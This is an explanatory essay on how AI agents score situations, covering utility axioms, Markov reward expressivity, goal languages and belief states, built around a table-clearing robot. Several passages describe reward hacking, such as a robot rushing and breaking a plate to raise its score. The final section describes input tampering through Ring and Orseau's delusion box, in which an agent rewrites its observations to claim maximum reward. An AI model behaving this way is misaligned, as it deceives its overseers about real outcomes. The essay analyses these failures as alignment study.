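# How machine agents judge how good a situation is

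## What it means for a machine to evaluate a situation

In artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. Thermostats, chess programs, delivery robots and software that books flights are all agents. An agent that can take several actions usually chooses between them by comparing the situations they lead to. Evaluation makes this comparison possible by turning a description of each situation into a score, or at least a place in a ranking. An evaluator is whatever produces the score or ranking, such as a one-line formula, a trained neural network, or a person who watches and gives marks.

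The subject draws on economics and decision theory, where people studied preference long before robots existed. It also draws on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves its behaviour by trying actions and receiving numerical feedback.

### The table

Take a household robot whose user says "clear the table" and leaves the room. Eight items stand on the table: seven dishes and a half-full glass. The glass belongs to a guest who has stepped outside and is coming back. The designer of the robot gave it a simple score, minus one for each item still on the table. Four ways the evening could end:

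| End situation | User's rank | Items left | Designer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| B: all cleared except the guest's glass | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| A: all cleared, the guest's glass included | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| C: nothing moved | 3 | 8 | −8 |
| D: all cleared, one plate broken | 4 | 0 | 0 |

To the user, taking the guest's drink is a small rudeness that a new drink repairs, and an uncleared table is a nuisance, but breaking a plate is permanent. The designer's score counts only the nuisance. It ranks D equal to A and above B, the user's favorite ending. Of the six possible pairs among the four endings, the score matches the user's ranking on two (B over C, and A over C), ties one and reverses three.

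### From the world to a choice

A state is a full description of the relevant part of the world at one moment. For the table, it includes where each item is, whether it is whole, and whether the guest is coming back. If each of the eight items is either on or off the table and either whole or broken, and the guest either returns or doesn't, even this small world has 4⁸ × 2 = 131,072 states. The designer's score gives each state one of nine values, from 0 down to −8, and doesn't depend on whether the guest is coming back or whether the plate is whole, the two facts that matter most to the user.

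The robot has only an observation of the state, meaning what its sensors report, which may omit or misreport parts of it. For example, a camera image of a half-full glass may not show whether a guest is in the hallway or has gone home. Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how an agent acts on its observations in a loop. Each observation updates the agent's internal state, which is its running estimate of the world. A policy, the rule for choosing actions, then maps that estimate to the next action. In the survey's first diagram, the agent also computes its own reward by comparing its internal state with its goal.

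The agent observes the world, estimates its state from that observation, scores the estimate, and uses the score to choose what to do. Even a correct formula gives the wrong score if the robot has miscounted the plates. Textbooks often avoid this problem by assuming that the observation reveals the whole state ("full observability"), which is reasonable for a board game but rarely true in a dining room.

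### Goal tests and graded scores

The simplest evaluator is a goal test, which returns yes or no. *Agent Design Space*, part of David Poole and Alan Mackworth's AI textbook (artint.info), distinguishes achievement goals, which must be true in the final state, from maintenance goals, which must be true in every state. In their example, a robot should bring Sam a coffee and a banana (achievement) without making a mess or hurting anyone (maintenance).

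The test "nothing is left on the table" passes A and D. Adding the maintenance goal "nothing breaks" improves the test by removing D, but B still fails along with C, and the test doesn't show that B was a near miss. A more careful designer might write "every item in use is on the table and every other item is off it, with nothing broken". Only B passes this test, so if B is out of reach, say because the robot has already put the glass in the dishwasher, every remaining option fails, and the test gives no reason to prefer A to breaking the china. A robot can carry out many everyday instructions only to some degree. The textbook's example is "clean up the lab, and put everything where it belongs".

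A graded score gives partial credit. Murphy's survey describes both graded and ungraded rewards for the same task. The reward can be 1 in the goal state and 0 everywhere else, or it can measure how similar the present state is to the goal. If the state is an image and the goal is a sentence, a vision-language model (a network trained on pictures and text together) can turn both into lists of numbers, and the similarity of the lists serves as the score. Grading requires someone to decide how much each kind of failure counts relative to the others, such as whether one broken plate is as bad as three dirty ones or thirty.

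### Ranking and measuring

The user's list, B then A then C then D, is an ordinal judgement because it only ranks the options. A cardinal judgement also includes how large the differences between them are. In artint.info's example, Sam prefers cappuccino to black coffee and black coffee to tea, which is an ordinal preference. It becomes cardinal when it also includes how much longer Sam would wait, or how much more mess he would accept, for a really good coffee.

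Economists have disagreed about whether anyone can measure how much better one option is than another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they once thought people pursued quantities of pleasure, so the size of the difference between two options mattered. Vilfredo Pareto objected in 1909 that nobody could measure such quantities accurately, and that social scientists should use only ordinal comparisons, which rank options.

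An agent that faces risk needs more than a ranking of outcomes. Suppose the robot can leave the table alone, which gives C for certain, or start clearing, which gives B nine times in ten and D once in ten. If B is worth 10 points, C 0 and D −5, clearing is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 = 8.5 on average, so the robot should clear. If D is worth −100 instead, the average falls to −1, so the robot should leave the table alone. Both sets of numbers fit the user's ranking, so the ranking alone can't settle the choice. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that expected value (the average weighted by probability) puts uncertain prospects in the same order as the preferences do. Such a function exists only if the preferences meet certain conditions.

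Public health services in several countries use a cardinal scale of this kind, the quality-adjusted life year, which artint.info describes. It assigns 1 to a year in full health and 0 to death, and adds up the values over the years a treatment is likely to give, so five years at 0.6 count the same as three in full health. The designer's table score is also cardinal in form. If it is read as a utility, the step from C to B is seven times as large as the step from B to A. The user never stated that ratio, and the step from B to A goes in the wrong direction.

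### Adding up over time

So far only final outcomes have had scores. A robot acts step by step, and its trajectory is the whole sequence of states and actions it passes through. The standard model for this is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on anything earlier. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* explains that the model is meant to capture how an action affects both the immediate reward and the situations that follow, and through them later rewards.

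A reward is the score given to one step or one state for its own sake. The return is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory, usually with later ones counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards in order, and the discount factor γ (gamma) is at least 0 and less than 1. When γ is 0, only the next reward counts. As γ approaches 1, later rewards count almost as much as the next one.

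Discounting makes earlier rewards worth more to the agent than later ones. In Murphy's example with γ = 0.99, a prize of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. Discounting also makes it possible to compare endless sequences of rewards. artint.info's *Decision Processes* points out that an endless run of 1s and an endless run of 100s both add up to infinity, so a plain total cannot separate them. The long-run average can, but it is the same for a million points today followed by 1s forever as for nothing today followed by 1s forever. A discounted sum is higher for the sequence with the million, and it stays finite as long as the rewards themselves are bounded.

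Suppose the table robot receives the designer's score as a reward after every step, for eight steps, with γ = 0.9. If it carries one item at a time and takes the glass last, its rewards are −7, −6, and so on up to 0, and its return is about −23.0. If it leaves the glass, the return is −23.5. If it stands still, the return is −45.6. If it takes the items in two armfuls of four and drops a plate on the second trip, the return is −4. Scored only at the end of the evening, D tied with A, but over the whole trajectory D's return is 19 points higher. The discount has little to do with this (without it, the four returns are −28, −29, −64 and −4). The robot gains by hurrying because the score subtracts points at every step for every item still on the table, a rule that a designer could easily choose without thinking of it as an instruction to rush.

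The value of a state under a given policy is the return an agent can expect from that state onward, averaged over the returns of all the trajectories that might follow. An example from artint.info shows why the difference between reward and value matters. Sam is either healthy or sick and can either party or relax for the weekend. Partying always brings the larger immediate reward (10 against 7 when healthy, 2 against 0 when sick), but a sick Sam has a 50% chance of recovering by relaxing and only a 10% chance by partying. With a discount factor of γ = 0.8 and the best choices from then on, relaxing while sick is worth 23.81 and partying while sick is worth 22.0. Sam should therefore party when healthy but relax when sick, even though relaxing while sick brings no immediate reward.

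The same goes for a robot carrying a tottering stack of plates across the kitchen. Nothing has broken yet, so the reward is the same as for a steady stack, but the value should be lower. It will be lower only if the reward penalizes breakage when it happens. The designer's score doesn't, so even a perfect calculation of value would rate the two stacks equally. Calculating values is also hard, because nobody can try out every future.

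### What the user wants, what the designer wrote, what the machine computes

People often say "the robot's objective" as if it were one thing. In the table example there are at least three.

The true objective is what the user or designer wants, whether or not anyone has written it down. Here it is the ranking B, A, C, D, together with the rankings the user would give for situations nobody has listed. The written objective is the designer's formula, which gives minus one per item. The computed score is the number the program produces that evening, using a camera image and object-counting software. Introductions to reinforcement learning tend to obscure the computed score, because the standard model treats the reward as a signal that the environment sends. A dining table sends no such signal, so software has to produce the number, and that software can have faults of its own.

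Suppose the object counter fails to detect clear glass. In situation B the written formula gives −1, but the machine computes 0, so the robot stops and leaves the glass where it is. The user is delighted, but only because the counter's error cancelled an error in the formula, which penalises a glass the user wants left alone. The next evening the guest drinks red wine, the counter detects the glass, and the robot takes it to the kitchen. The robot's good behaviour on the first evening was therefore weak evidence that its objective was correct, and repairing only the counter would make its behaviour worse.

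A proxy is the objective an agent is given or learns in place of the true one. It can be a formula or a reward model, which is a network trained to predict how highly people would rate an output or a situation. Some gap between the proxy and the true objective is almost unavoidable and often harmless. For example, the designer's score would work well enough in a house without guests or breakable plates. The gap becomes misspecification when it changes which behaviour scores best. An agent is reward hacking if it then scores well in a way the designer did not intend and would not want, as the robot with its armfuls does. Proxies are hardest to avoid where nobody can measure the real target. artint.info gives the example of using student ratings as a proxy for teacher effectiveness, and warns that an agent optimising the measurement may not optimise what people wanted.

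The phrase "what the user or designer wants" also obscures possible disagreement. The user and designer are usually the same person in a laboratory, as artint.info's *Prospect Theory* remarks, but not in a product. When a company sells a diagnostic program to a doctor, the values built into its advice might be the company's, the doctor's, the patient's or society's. Poole and Mackworth (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence 3e, Lecture 12.4*, add the payer, experts and "voters on the Internet" to the candidates. The choice affects even people who never use the system. If sighted people set the utility of a year lived blind, they will probably set it low, and the scale then treats blind people's lives as worth less. In the table example, the manufacturer may care about fast demonstrations and few complaints over broken china, the user about a pleasant evening, and the guest about the drink.

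Some writers think it is a mistake to ask whose preferences a machine should serve. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that preferences fail to capture much of what people mean by their values, and that a single utility number neglects values that may have no common measure. It proposes aligning systems with normative standards appropriate to their social role. For the robot, these might be the standards of a good waiter, who does not take away a half-full glass without asking, whatever the host prefers. The standard would then come from the robot's role rather than from preferences, but the robot would still need some way to tell whether it was meeting that standard.

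### Acting well without a score

An agent can behave well without evaluating anything while it runs. A thermostat switches the heating on when the room is cold and off when it is hot, without assigning a number to comfort. The textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents*, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, describes a vacuum cleaner as a table that pairs what it perceives with what it does. Changing the actions in the table makes a different agent. Deciding which actions are right requires evaluation, but the person who fills in the table can do all of it beforehand. A reader's notes on the chapter, *Russell Norvig Chapter 02*, record that the designer provides the performance measure and that the machine may or may not represent it explicitly.

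Training can also produce an agent that picks actions without estimating value. In what Murphy calls policy search, a learning algorithm adjusts the policy directly to raise the expected return. Many such methods also train a value estimate to make learning more stable, but the finished policy can pick actions without it. Someone who looked for the objective inside a robot trained this way might find only a mapping from images to movements.

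A hand-written rule, such as "Carry empty dishes one at a time, and leave any glass with liquid in it," can also get the robot to B without scoring any situations. But a robot following this rule would leave an unfinished drink on the table even if the guest had gone home an hour ago.

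## When a ranking of outcomes can be turned into a single number

The user's list for the table, B then A then C then D, can be turned into a score by giving each better ending a larger number. The numbers 4, 3, 2 and 1 work, and so do 1,000, 3, 2.9 and −50. This is possible because the list is complete and transitive. Complete means that for any two endings, the user either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitive means that if B is at least as good as A, and A is at least as good as C, then B is at least as good as C. If a user preferred B to A, A to C and C to B, no score could represent those preferences, because B's number would have to be larger than itself.

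A score of this kind ranks outcomes but doesn't measure how much better one is than another, so it can't settle risky choices, such as whether the robot should clear the table or leave it alone. The usual remedy is to ask people about gambles as well as outcomes.

### Four conditions on gambles

A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out when preferences over lotteries fit a numerical scale. They needed four conditions, usually known as axioms:

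1. Completeness: the user can compare any two lotteries, if only to call them equally good.
2. Transitivity: the comparisons never run in a circle.
3. Independence: if the user prefers B to A, the user also prefers "B on heads, C on tails" to "A on heads, C on tails", for any coin that can land heads.
4. Continuity: given a best, a middle and a worst lottery, some probability makes the user indifferent between the middle one for certain and a gamble on the other two.

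The independence axiom needs the most defending. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, ask the reader to imagine that the coin has landed but nobody has looked. If it shows tails, the user gets C whichever lottery they chose. If it shows heads, the user gets A or B depending on their choice, and they prefer B. Either way, the user loses nothing by choosing the lottery with B in it.

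Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences have a utility function exactly when they meet all four axioms. The function, u, gives each lottery the average of its outcomes' utilities:

u(B with probability p, otherwise D) = p·u(B) + (1 − p)·u(D)

The standard proof builds the function step by step, so it also shows how to measure it. The best ending, B, scores 1 and the worst, D, scores 0. The user then chooses between C (the untouched table) for certain and a gamble that gives B with probability p and D otherwise. The user takes the gamble when p is close to 1 and keeps C when p is close to 0. If the user is indifferent at p = 0.4, C scores 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4. If the user is indifferent between A and the gamble at p = 0.9, A scores 0.9. The robot can now judge gambles that the user never considered. For example, a hurried clearing that gives B with probability 0.7 and D otherwise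 scores 0.7, so it is better than leaving the table alone.

The earlier sums, with B at 10 points and C at 0, also fit this scale. With D at −5, the break-even point for C is 33%, and with D at −100, it is 91%. The robot's best choice changed because clearing offered a 90% chance of B, which is well above 33% but just below 91%.

The choice of 1 for B and 0 for D was arbitrary. If the scale had set B at 100 and D at 20, the same answers would have put A at 92 and C at 52. Multiplying a utility function by a positive number a and adding any number b leaves every choice the same, because the average of a·u + b is a times the average of u, plus b. Other changes can alter choices even if they keep the endings in the same order. Squaring the scores, for example, moves C from 0.4 to 0.16, so a 30% chance of B now beats C, although the user prefers C to that gamble.

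Temperature works the same way. Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros and different degrees, so "twice as hot" means nothing on either, but if one rise is larger than another in Celsius, it is also larger in Fahrenheit. Likewise, whether B is two and a half times as good as C depends on the scale, but the step from C to A is 1.25 times the step from D to C on every permitted scale. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, make this point in terms borrowed from linguistics. A utility of 4.3 has no meaning on its own, and two utility functions mean the same thing when they represent the same preferences. Two people's scales therefore have no common unit, which becomes a practical obstacle when an agent has to weigh rival objectives.

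Whether people (or language models) choose this way is an empirical matter. The economist Maurice Allais described the best-known exception in 1953. Many people prefer a guaranteed million to a lottery with an 89% chance of one million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing, yet many of them also prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. No utility function allows both choices, because removing an 89% chance of a million from each option in the first pair gives the second pair. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) reply to such evidence that expressing a goal is different from how people behave when pursuing it. This is a fair reply for people who regard their Allais choices as a mistake, but it is less persuasive for those who stand by them after reflection, because their aversion to risk is then part of the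 goal.

### One reward for each step

The axioms apply to whole trajectories as well as to end situations. If every possible evening counts as an outcome, each one gets a utility. Bowling and colleagues observe that the reward for a step can then be defined as the utility of the history including that step minus the utility of the history before it. When the agent adds up these rewards, the intermediate utilities cancel, leaving the utility of the whole evening. But the reward for picking up a napkin might then depend on everything that has happened since the robot entered the room, and an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute it. Standard reinforcement learning instead uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest state, action and next state.

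Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis in 2004, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" comes down to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal that the agent receives. The hypothesis is easy to satisfy for one fully specified behaviour. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note that the designer can give +1 whenever the agent takes the desired action and −1 otherwise. However, writing that reward requires the designer to already know the right action in every state.

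Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, tested the hypothesis on richer goals. They imagined a designer, Alice, with a task in mind, and a learning agent, Bob, who maximises whatever reward Alice writes. The task can be a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies, or a partial ranking of trajectories. For each of these forms, they found a task in some environment that no Markov reward can express.

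Their smallest counterexample has two states and two actions, and it translates to the dining room. The guest has left a glass and a napkin. The user is content for the robot to take both or leave both, but taking one without the other looks careless. The robot deals with the glass and then the napkin, and its state records only which item is in front of it. A Markov reward therefore consists of four numbers:

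| Behaviour | Acceptable? | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Take both | Yes | glass-take + napkin-take |
| Leave both | Yes | glass-leave + napkin-leave |
| Take the glass only | No | glass-take + napkin-leave |
| Take the napkin only | No | glass-leave + napkin-take |

The two acceptable returns add up to the same total as the two unacceptable ones, because each pair uses all four numbers once. So the acceptable returns can't both be higher than the unacceptable ones, whatever numbers Alice chooses. Discounting multiplies the napkin's numbers by γ, which doesn't change this result. (In the original, the acceptable policies are the two that choose different actions in the two states. Swapping the names of the actions in one state gives the version here.) DeepMind's (2021) summary of the work gives a more visual example, in which a robot should go all the way round a grid, either clockwise or anticlockwise.

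In the appendix to the same paper, Abel, Dabney and colleagues turn the search for a reward into a linear program, a standard optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. Their method either returns a reward that expresses the task or reports correctly that none exists. It requires that rewards can be any real number. If the designer may use only a fixed, finite set of values, deciding whether a suitable reward exists becomes NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method that stays fast as the problem grows. They also prove that a task can be expressible in each of two environments, such as two different kitchens, while no single reward expresses it in both.

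### The fifth axiom

Bowling and colleagues asked exactly which preferences a Markov reward can represent. Their answer is the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms plus a fifth, temporal γ-indifference. Take any two futures, A and B, and put the same step t in front of each. The axiom requires this to multiply the difference between the futures by a factor between 0 and 1, and to have no other effect on the comparison:

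u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) · [u(A) − u(B)]

The factor γ(t) may depend on the step t but not on the futures that follow it. Bowling and colleagues state the axiom as indifference between two lotteries, so that it doesn't assume utilities. When the factor is 1, an even chance of "t then A" or "B" is as good as an even chance of "t then B" or "A". The agent goes through t with the same probability in both lotteries, and it must be indifferent to which future t delays.

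The preferences about the glass and the napkin break this rule. If the robot has taken the glass, taking the napkin is better than leaving it. A factor that can't be negative can't reverse a preference, so taking the napkin must also be better by itself. But if the robot has left the glass, leaving the napkin is better. By the same reasoning, leaving the napkin must then be better by itself, which contradicts the first conclusion.

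When preferences do satisfy all five axioms, the utility of a history h that begins with step t is

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

with the empty history at 0. So the discount factor isn't a free technical setting. The preferences determine it, and it may differ from step to step. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this is a real gap between theorem and practice, because the usual model has one constant discount.

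Bowling and colleagues show that r is unique up to a positive multiple, so the designer also loses the freedom to add a constant. Suppose the designer dislikes negative numbers and adds 10 to every reward the table robot receives. Each step now earns the robot at least 2, and if it decides when the evening ends, it does best by never finishing.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh reached a similar result a year earlier and ordered the possible extra conditions by strictness. The mildest, memorylessness, requires that the past never change which of two futures is better. It yields a reward for each step and a positive multiplier on everything that comes after. Unlike a discount, this multiplier may exceed 1. Additivity is stricter and yields an undiscounted sum of rewards. Bowling and colleagues prove that their own axiom covers both cases. Additivity corresponds to a multiplier of 1 everywhere,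 and memorylessness to a multiplier with no upper limit.

The strictest condition is path-obliviousness, under which only the start and end states matter. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh give chess and freestyle swimming as examples that meet it, and figure skating as one that doesn't. Under this condition, the utility of a trajectory is φ(end) − φ(start), where φ assigns a number called a "potential" to each state. If the user cares only about how the table looks when the guest returns, the calibrated scores can serve as potentials. The robot starts in C, at 0.4, so it receives a total of 0.6 for reaching B, 0.5 for A, nothing for staying in C and −0.4 for D, whatever its route or speed. Potentials therefore give it no reason to hurry, unlike the designer's step-by-step penalty, under which the evening with two hasty armfuls and a broken plate scored highest.

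Most of the failures so far are failures of memory, and a designer can often fix them by adding information to the state. If the state records whether the glass is still on the table, the napkin's reward can depend on it and the counterexample disappears. The same fix works for some attitudes to risk. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first receives 0 or 1 by chance, then chooses 0 or 1, and wants a high total with little variance. Always choosing 1 gives an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first reward gives exactly 1 every time, which is better if the agent subtracts more than twice the variance from the average. To follow that plan, the agent has to remember its first reward. However, each yes-or-no fact added to the state can double the number of states.

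This repair doesn't work for one of Abel and colleagues' counterexamples, in which Alice may prefer one policy to another that differs only in a state the agent never reaches. Bowling and colleagues rule out such preferences by assuming that policies are equally good if they produce the same histories with the same probabilities. A parent might object that a robot that would snatch a glass from a child is worse than one that wouldn't, even in a house that no child visits. If the parent thinks a child might visit, the two robots' histories have different probabilities, and the objection goes away. If the parent is certain that no child will visit, the preference is about the robot's character, and a reward based on what happens can't express it.

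### Is one number enough?

In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver and colleagues went further than Sutton, writing that intelligence and its abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximization of reward" (quoted by Bowling and colleagues). This is mainly a claim about what produces intelligence, not about which goals a reward can express, so someone could accept it and still think reward is a poor way to specify what a user wants. Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022). According to Subramani and colleagues, they argue that rewards need several components, and that a single number is insufficient both for developing artificial general intelligence and for aligning it with people.

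Bowling and colleagues give the example of an autonomous taxi that should be safe, punctual and energy-efficient. To combine these goals into one score, the designer has to set exchange rates, such as how much extra crash risk to accept for each minute saved. The case for keeping separate scores is that no such rate looks right, and that a single number hides the rate the designer chose. A defender of a single number can reply that the taxi has to drive at some speed, and that any consistent way of choosing the speed implies a rate, so the designer may as well write it down.

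The theorems make this argument more precise but don't settle it. Anyone who says that no single number can express a goal must reject at least one of the axioms, and it is fair to ask which. Subramani and colleagues list several objectives that violate the axioms, but they don't decide whether the axioms or the objectives are at fault.

Completeness is the axiom that critics attack most often. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) draws on the philosopher Ruth Chang's work on values that resist comparison. Happiness and justice may be incomparable. A walk on the beach and a good breakfast may be incommensurable, meaning that no common unit measures both. A stick can be greater than a billiard ball in length or mass, but not simply "greater".

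Adding a small bonus to one option can distinguish incomparability from indifference. Suppose the user can't choose between a robot that spends the evening looking after the guest and one that finishes the chores so that a tired partner can sleep. If the user is indifferent, they should prefer the first robot once it also waters the plants. If they still can't choose, the two evenings are incomparable, and no pair of numbers can represent that, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Adding more information to the robot's state doesn't help, since the state isn't missing any.

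The robot must still do something, but its choice needn't reveal a preference, because it can pick an option without preferring it. Someone who takes one of two incomparable jobs needn't think it the better one, or accept the exchange rate that the choice seems to imply. A reward function has such a rate built in and applies it to every later case. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan ask designers to know which goals the five axioms exclude and to stay open to other ways of describing goals. They don't conclude that designers should abandon reward.

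*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* makes a deeper objection, that preferences are the wrong thing to measure even when they are complete and consistent. The axioms lend this some support, since they test only whether preferences fit together, and a host who enjoys broken china and ranks D first can satisfy them as easily as anyone else. The paper instead proposes standards suited to the system's social role, which do limit which rankings are acceptable. But applying those standards still involves deciding hard cases, such as whether a waiter should keep one table waiting or risk spilling soup at another. If those decisions satisfy the four axioms, a utility function represents them as well as it represents any preference. This part of the critique therefore concerns where the numbers come from, and only the part about values with no common measure counts against using a number at all.

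### Other ways to write a goal, and what they cost

In the most recent account of these questions, Abel and Ho treat reward as one goal language among many. Each language has a syntax, which governs how an agent can combine and compute with its expressions, and a semantics, which is the set of preferences the language can represent. On their view, the standard form of reward owes much of its position to its syntax, which suits dynamic programming, a way of calculating values by working backwards one step at a time. Subramani and colleagues compared 17 such languages in all 289 ordered pairs and found none that was both the most expressive and straightforward to optimise with current methods.

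**Vector scores.** The agent can receive several rewards at once and keep them separate. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) proves that, apart from degenerate cases, some multidimensional Markov reward can pick out any given set of deterministic policies. In the version that Subramani and colleagues describe, a policy is acceptable if every component reaches a minimum. Two components are enough for the glass and the napkin. The first gives +1 for taking the glass and −1 for taking the napkin, the second gives the reverse, and both totals must be at least 0. Taking both items or leaving both passes because each total is 0. Taking only one fails because one of the totals is −1.

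The weakness appears when the robot is allowed to decide by tossing a coin. If it takes only the glass on heads and only the napkin on tails, its average is 0 on both components, so it passes even though it does the wrong thing every time. Vector scores can also become unwieldy. To get the full expressive power that Subramani and colleagues prove for one family of them, a designer needs a separate reward function for every combination of state, action and next state. The small table world, which has 131,072 states, would need over 17 billion reward functions for each action.

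Under a **lexicographic order**, the agent compares options on the most important quantity first and looks at the next only to break ties, as a dictionary does with letters. This suits a user for whom no number of cleared dishes makes up for a broken plate. It violates continuity, because the agent won't accept even a tiny added chance of breakage in exchange for more cleared dishes, and some lexicographic orders can't be represented by any real-valued score. Taken literally, it also keeps the robot from ever touching the table, since every movement near china carries some risk. Abel and Ho mark lexicographic goals as unsuited to dynamic programming.

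A designer can set a constraint, such as asking a robot to clear as many dishes as possible while keeping the chance of breakage at or below 5%. Engineers often set goals this way, and algorithms exist for pursuing them. Bowling and colleagues show that such goals can violate both independence and continuity. Suppose plan P clears every dish with an 8% risk of breakage, and plan Q does nothing and has no risk. Q is better because P exceeds the limit. Now suppose that, under either plan, a fair coin decides whether the robot follows the plan or does nothing. With the coin toss, P has a 4% risk, which is within the limit, and clears half the dishes on average, so it is now better than Q. This violates independence, because mixing both plans with the same alternative should not change which is preferred. Whether that is a defect depends on the purpose of the limit. An insurer covering thousands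 of robots may care only about the overall rate of breakage, while the owner of one robot has little reason to like P better because a coin toss selected it.

**Temporal logic.** The designer can write the goal as a formula about the whole trajectory, using operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". The robot might have to satisfy "no plate ever breaks, the dishes are eventually off the table, and the glass stays until the guest has finished". Such formulas handle order and memory well, including the glass and the napkin. But a formula is either true or false of a given evening. Subramani and colleagues prove that when no outcome depends on chance, such a goal can't put three fixed policies in strict order, so it can't express the user's list of four.

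A small change in probability can also have a large effect on the score. A robot with a one-in-a-million chance of breaking a plate each evening will almost certainly break one if it runs forever. It therefore scores zero on "no plate ever breaks", the same as a robot that breaks one every night. Reward machines reduce the first of these problems by attaching a small memory to ordinary numerical rewards. The reward for the napkin can then depend on what happened to the glass, while still allowing degrees of success.

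An agent can leave some pairs of outcomes unranked. For example, it can keep several utility functions, each with a different exchange rate between values, and count one option as better only if every function scores it higher. The game theorist Robert Aumann developed utility theory without the completeness axiom in 1962. Leaving pairs unranked is the most direct way to handle incomparable values, but it leaves the agent without guidance in the hardest choices.

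Choosing arbitrarily among unranked options can leave the robot worse off. Suppose it is set to look after the guest and water the plants, and the user can't rank that against the evening of chores. The robot may switch to the chores, and then to looking after the guest without watering the plants, because the user can't rank that against the chores either. Each switch was permissible, but the robot has ended up with something plainly worse than what it started with. It can avoid this by remembering the options it has passed up and refusing anything worse than one of them, but its choice then depends on its history as well as the current situation.

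## Judging the world or judging the sensors

A utility function scores outcomes, but the robot in the dining room has only a camera image and a memory of earlier images and actions. The designer has to choose whether the function scores the image or the state of the table that the robot infers from it. If it scores the image, a picture of a clear table taped over the lens gets the highest score.

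### Scoring a belief

Suppose the camera can't tell an empty glass from a half-full one. A half-full glass belongs to a guest who is coming back, so on the scale measured earlier, leaving it scores 1 and taking it scores 0.9. Nobody needs an empty glass, so taking it scores 1, while leaving it is a very small nuisance and scores 0.95. The camera produces the same image in both cases, so any score computed from the image alone is also the same.

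The robot can do better with a belief state, which assigns a probability to each state the world might be in. It can then compare its actions by expected utility. If p is the probability that the glass is half full, then:

leave the glass: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0.95 = 0.95 + 0.05p

take the glass: p × 0.9 + (1 − p) × 1 = 1 − 0.1p

Leaving the glass is better when p is above one third. If 30% of the glasses on the table still have a drink in them at this hour, p starts at 30%. The camera image doesn't change that figure, because the image is equally likely whether or not the glass has a drink in it. Taking the glass scores 0.97 and leaving it 0.965, so the robot should take it. Then it hears a voice on the porch, which is four times as likely if the glass is half full. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by four, from 3:7 to 12:7, and p rises to 63%. Leaving the glass now scores 0.98 and taking it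 0.94.

The same calculation gives the value of gathering more information. Before it heard the voice, the robot could have lifted the glass and weighed it. It would then have known what to do and scored 1 in either case, compared with 0.97 for acting on its guess, so weighing is worthwhile if it lowers the score by less than 0.03. A robot that scores images has no such reason to lift the glass, because the image is the same once the glass is put back.

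*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) points out that a belief state can't contain more information than the history of actions and observations behind it. It adds that training a model to predict observations encourages it to represent a fact only if some possible future observation depends on that fact. If the robot never lifts a glass and nobody ever complains, its model may never learn to distinguish full glasses from empty ones.

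### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau asked what a very capable agent would do if it could rewrite its own inputs. They placed a device they called a delusion box between the world and the agent's sensors. At each step, the agent sends an ordinary action to the world and a small program to the box. The box runs the program on whatever the world sends back, and the agent receives only the result. At first the program passes everything through unchanged.

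Ring and Orseau considered four agents that score different things, each with access to a box that can alter its observations. A reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward as part of its observation, so it can program the box to report the maximum reward, 1, forever. Let P be the agent's probability that such a box exists, and r the average reward it expects without using one. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Not using it is worth at most P × r + (1 − P), since the agent can't get more than 1 even in a world without a box. Using the box is therefore the better choice once P exceeds 1/(2 − r). An agent that expects to average 0.5 without the box will switch by the time it is 67% sure the box exists, and one that expects 0.9 will switch by 91%. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to become as sure as it needs to be.

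A goal-seeking agent, which earns utility when its observations match a goal, uses the box if faking those observations takes fewer steps than reaching the goal. A prediction-seeking agent, which is rewarded for guessing its next observation, uses the box to make its observations monotonous. Only the knowledge-seeking agent, which gains from observations that rule out theories about the world, leaves the box alone most of the time. The box returns what the agent put into it, so its output rules out very little.

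The reinforcement-learning agent uses the box because its utility function is based on the reward signal, and the box is the most reliable way to raise that signal. None of these agents is mistaken about the box, and the reinforcement-learning agent can even still receive accurate information about everything except its reward. The agents are idealisations that no computer could run, and Ring and Orseau present most of their results as "statements" with "arguments" rather than theorems with proofs. But the argument for the reinforcement-learning agent needs little more than the inequality above, and it doesn't depend on how the agent makes its predictions.

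### Scoring the model

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) proposes computing utility in two steps. The agent first infers a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then applies the utility function to that model. He compares this with his concern for his dogs. He can neither see nor hear them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen and judges from that belief that they are reasonably happy.

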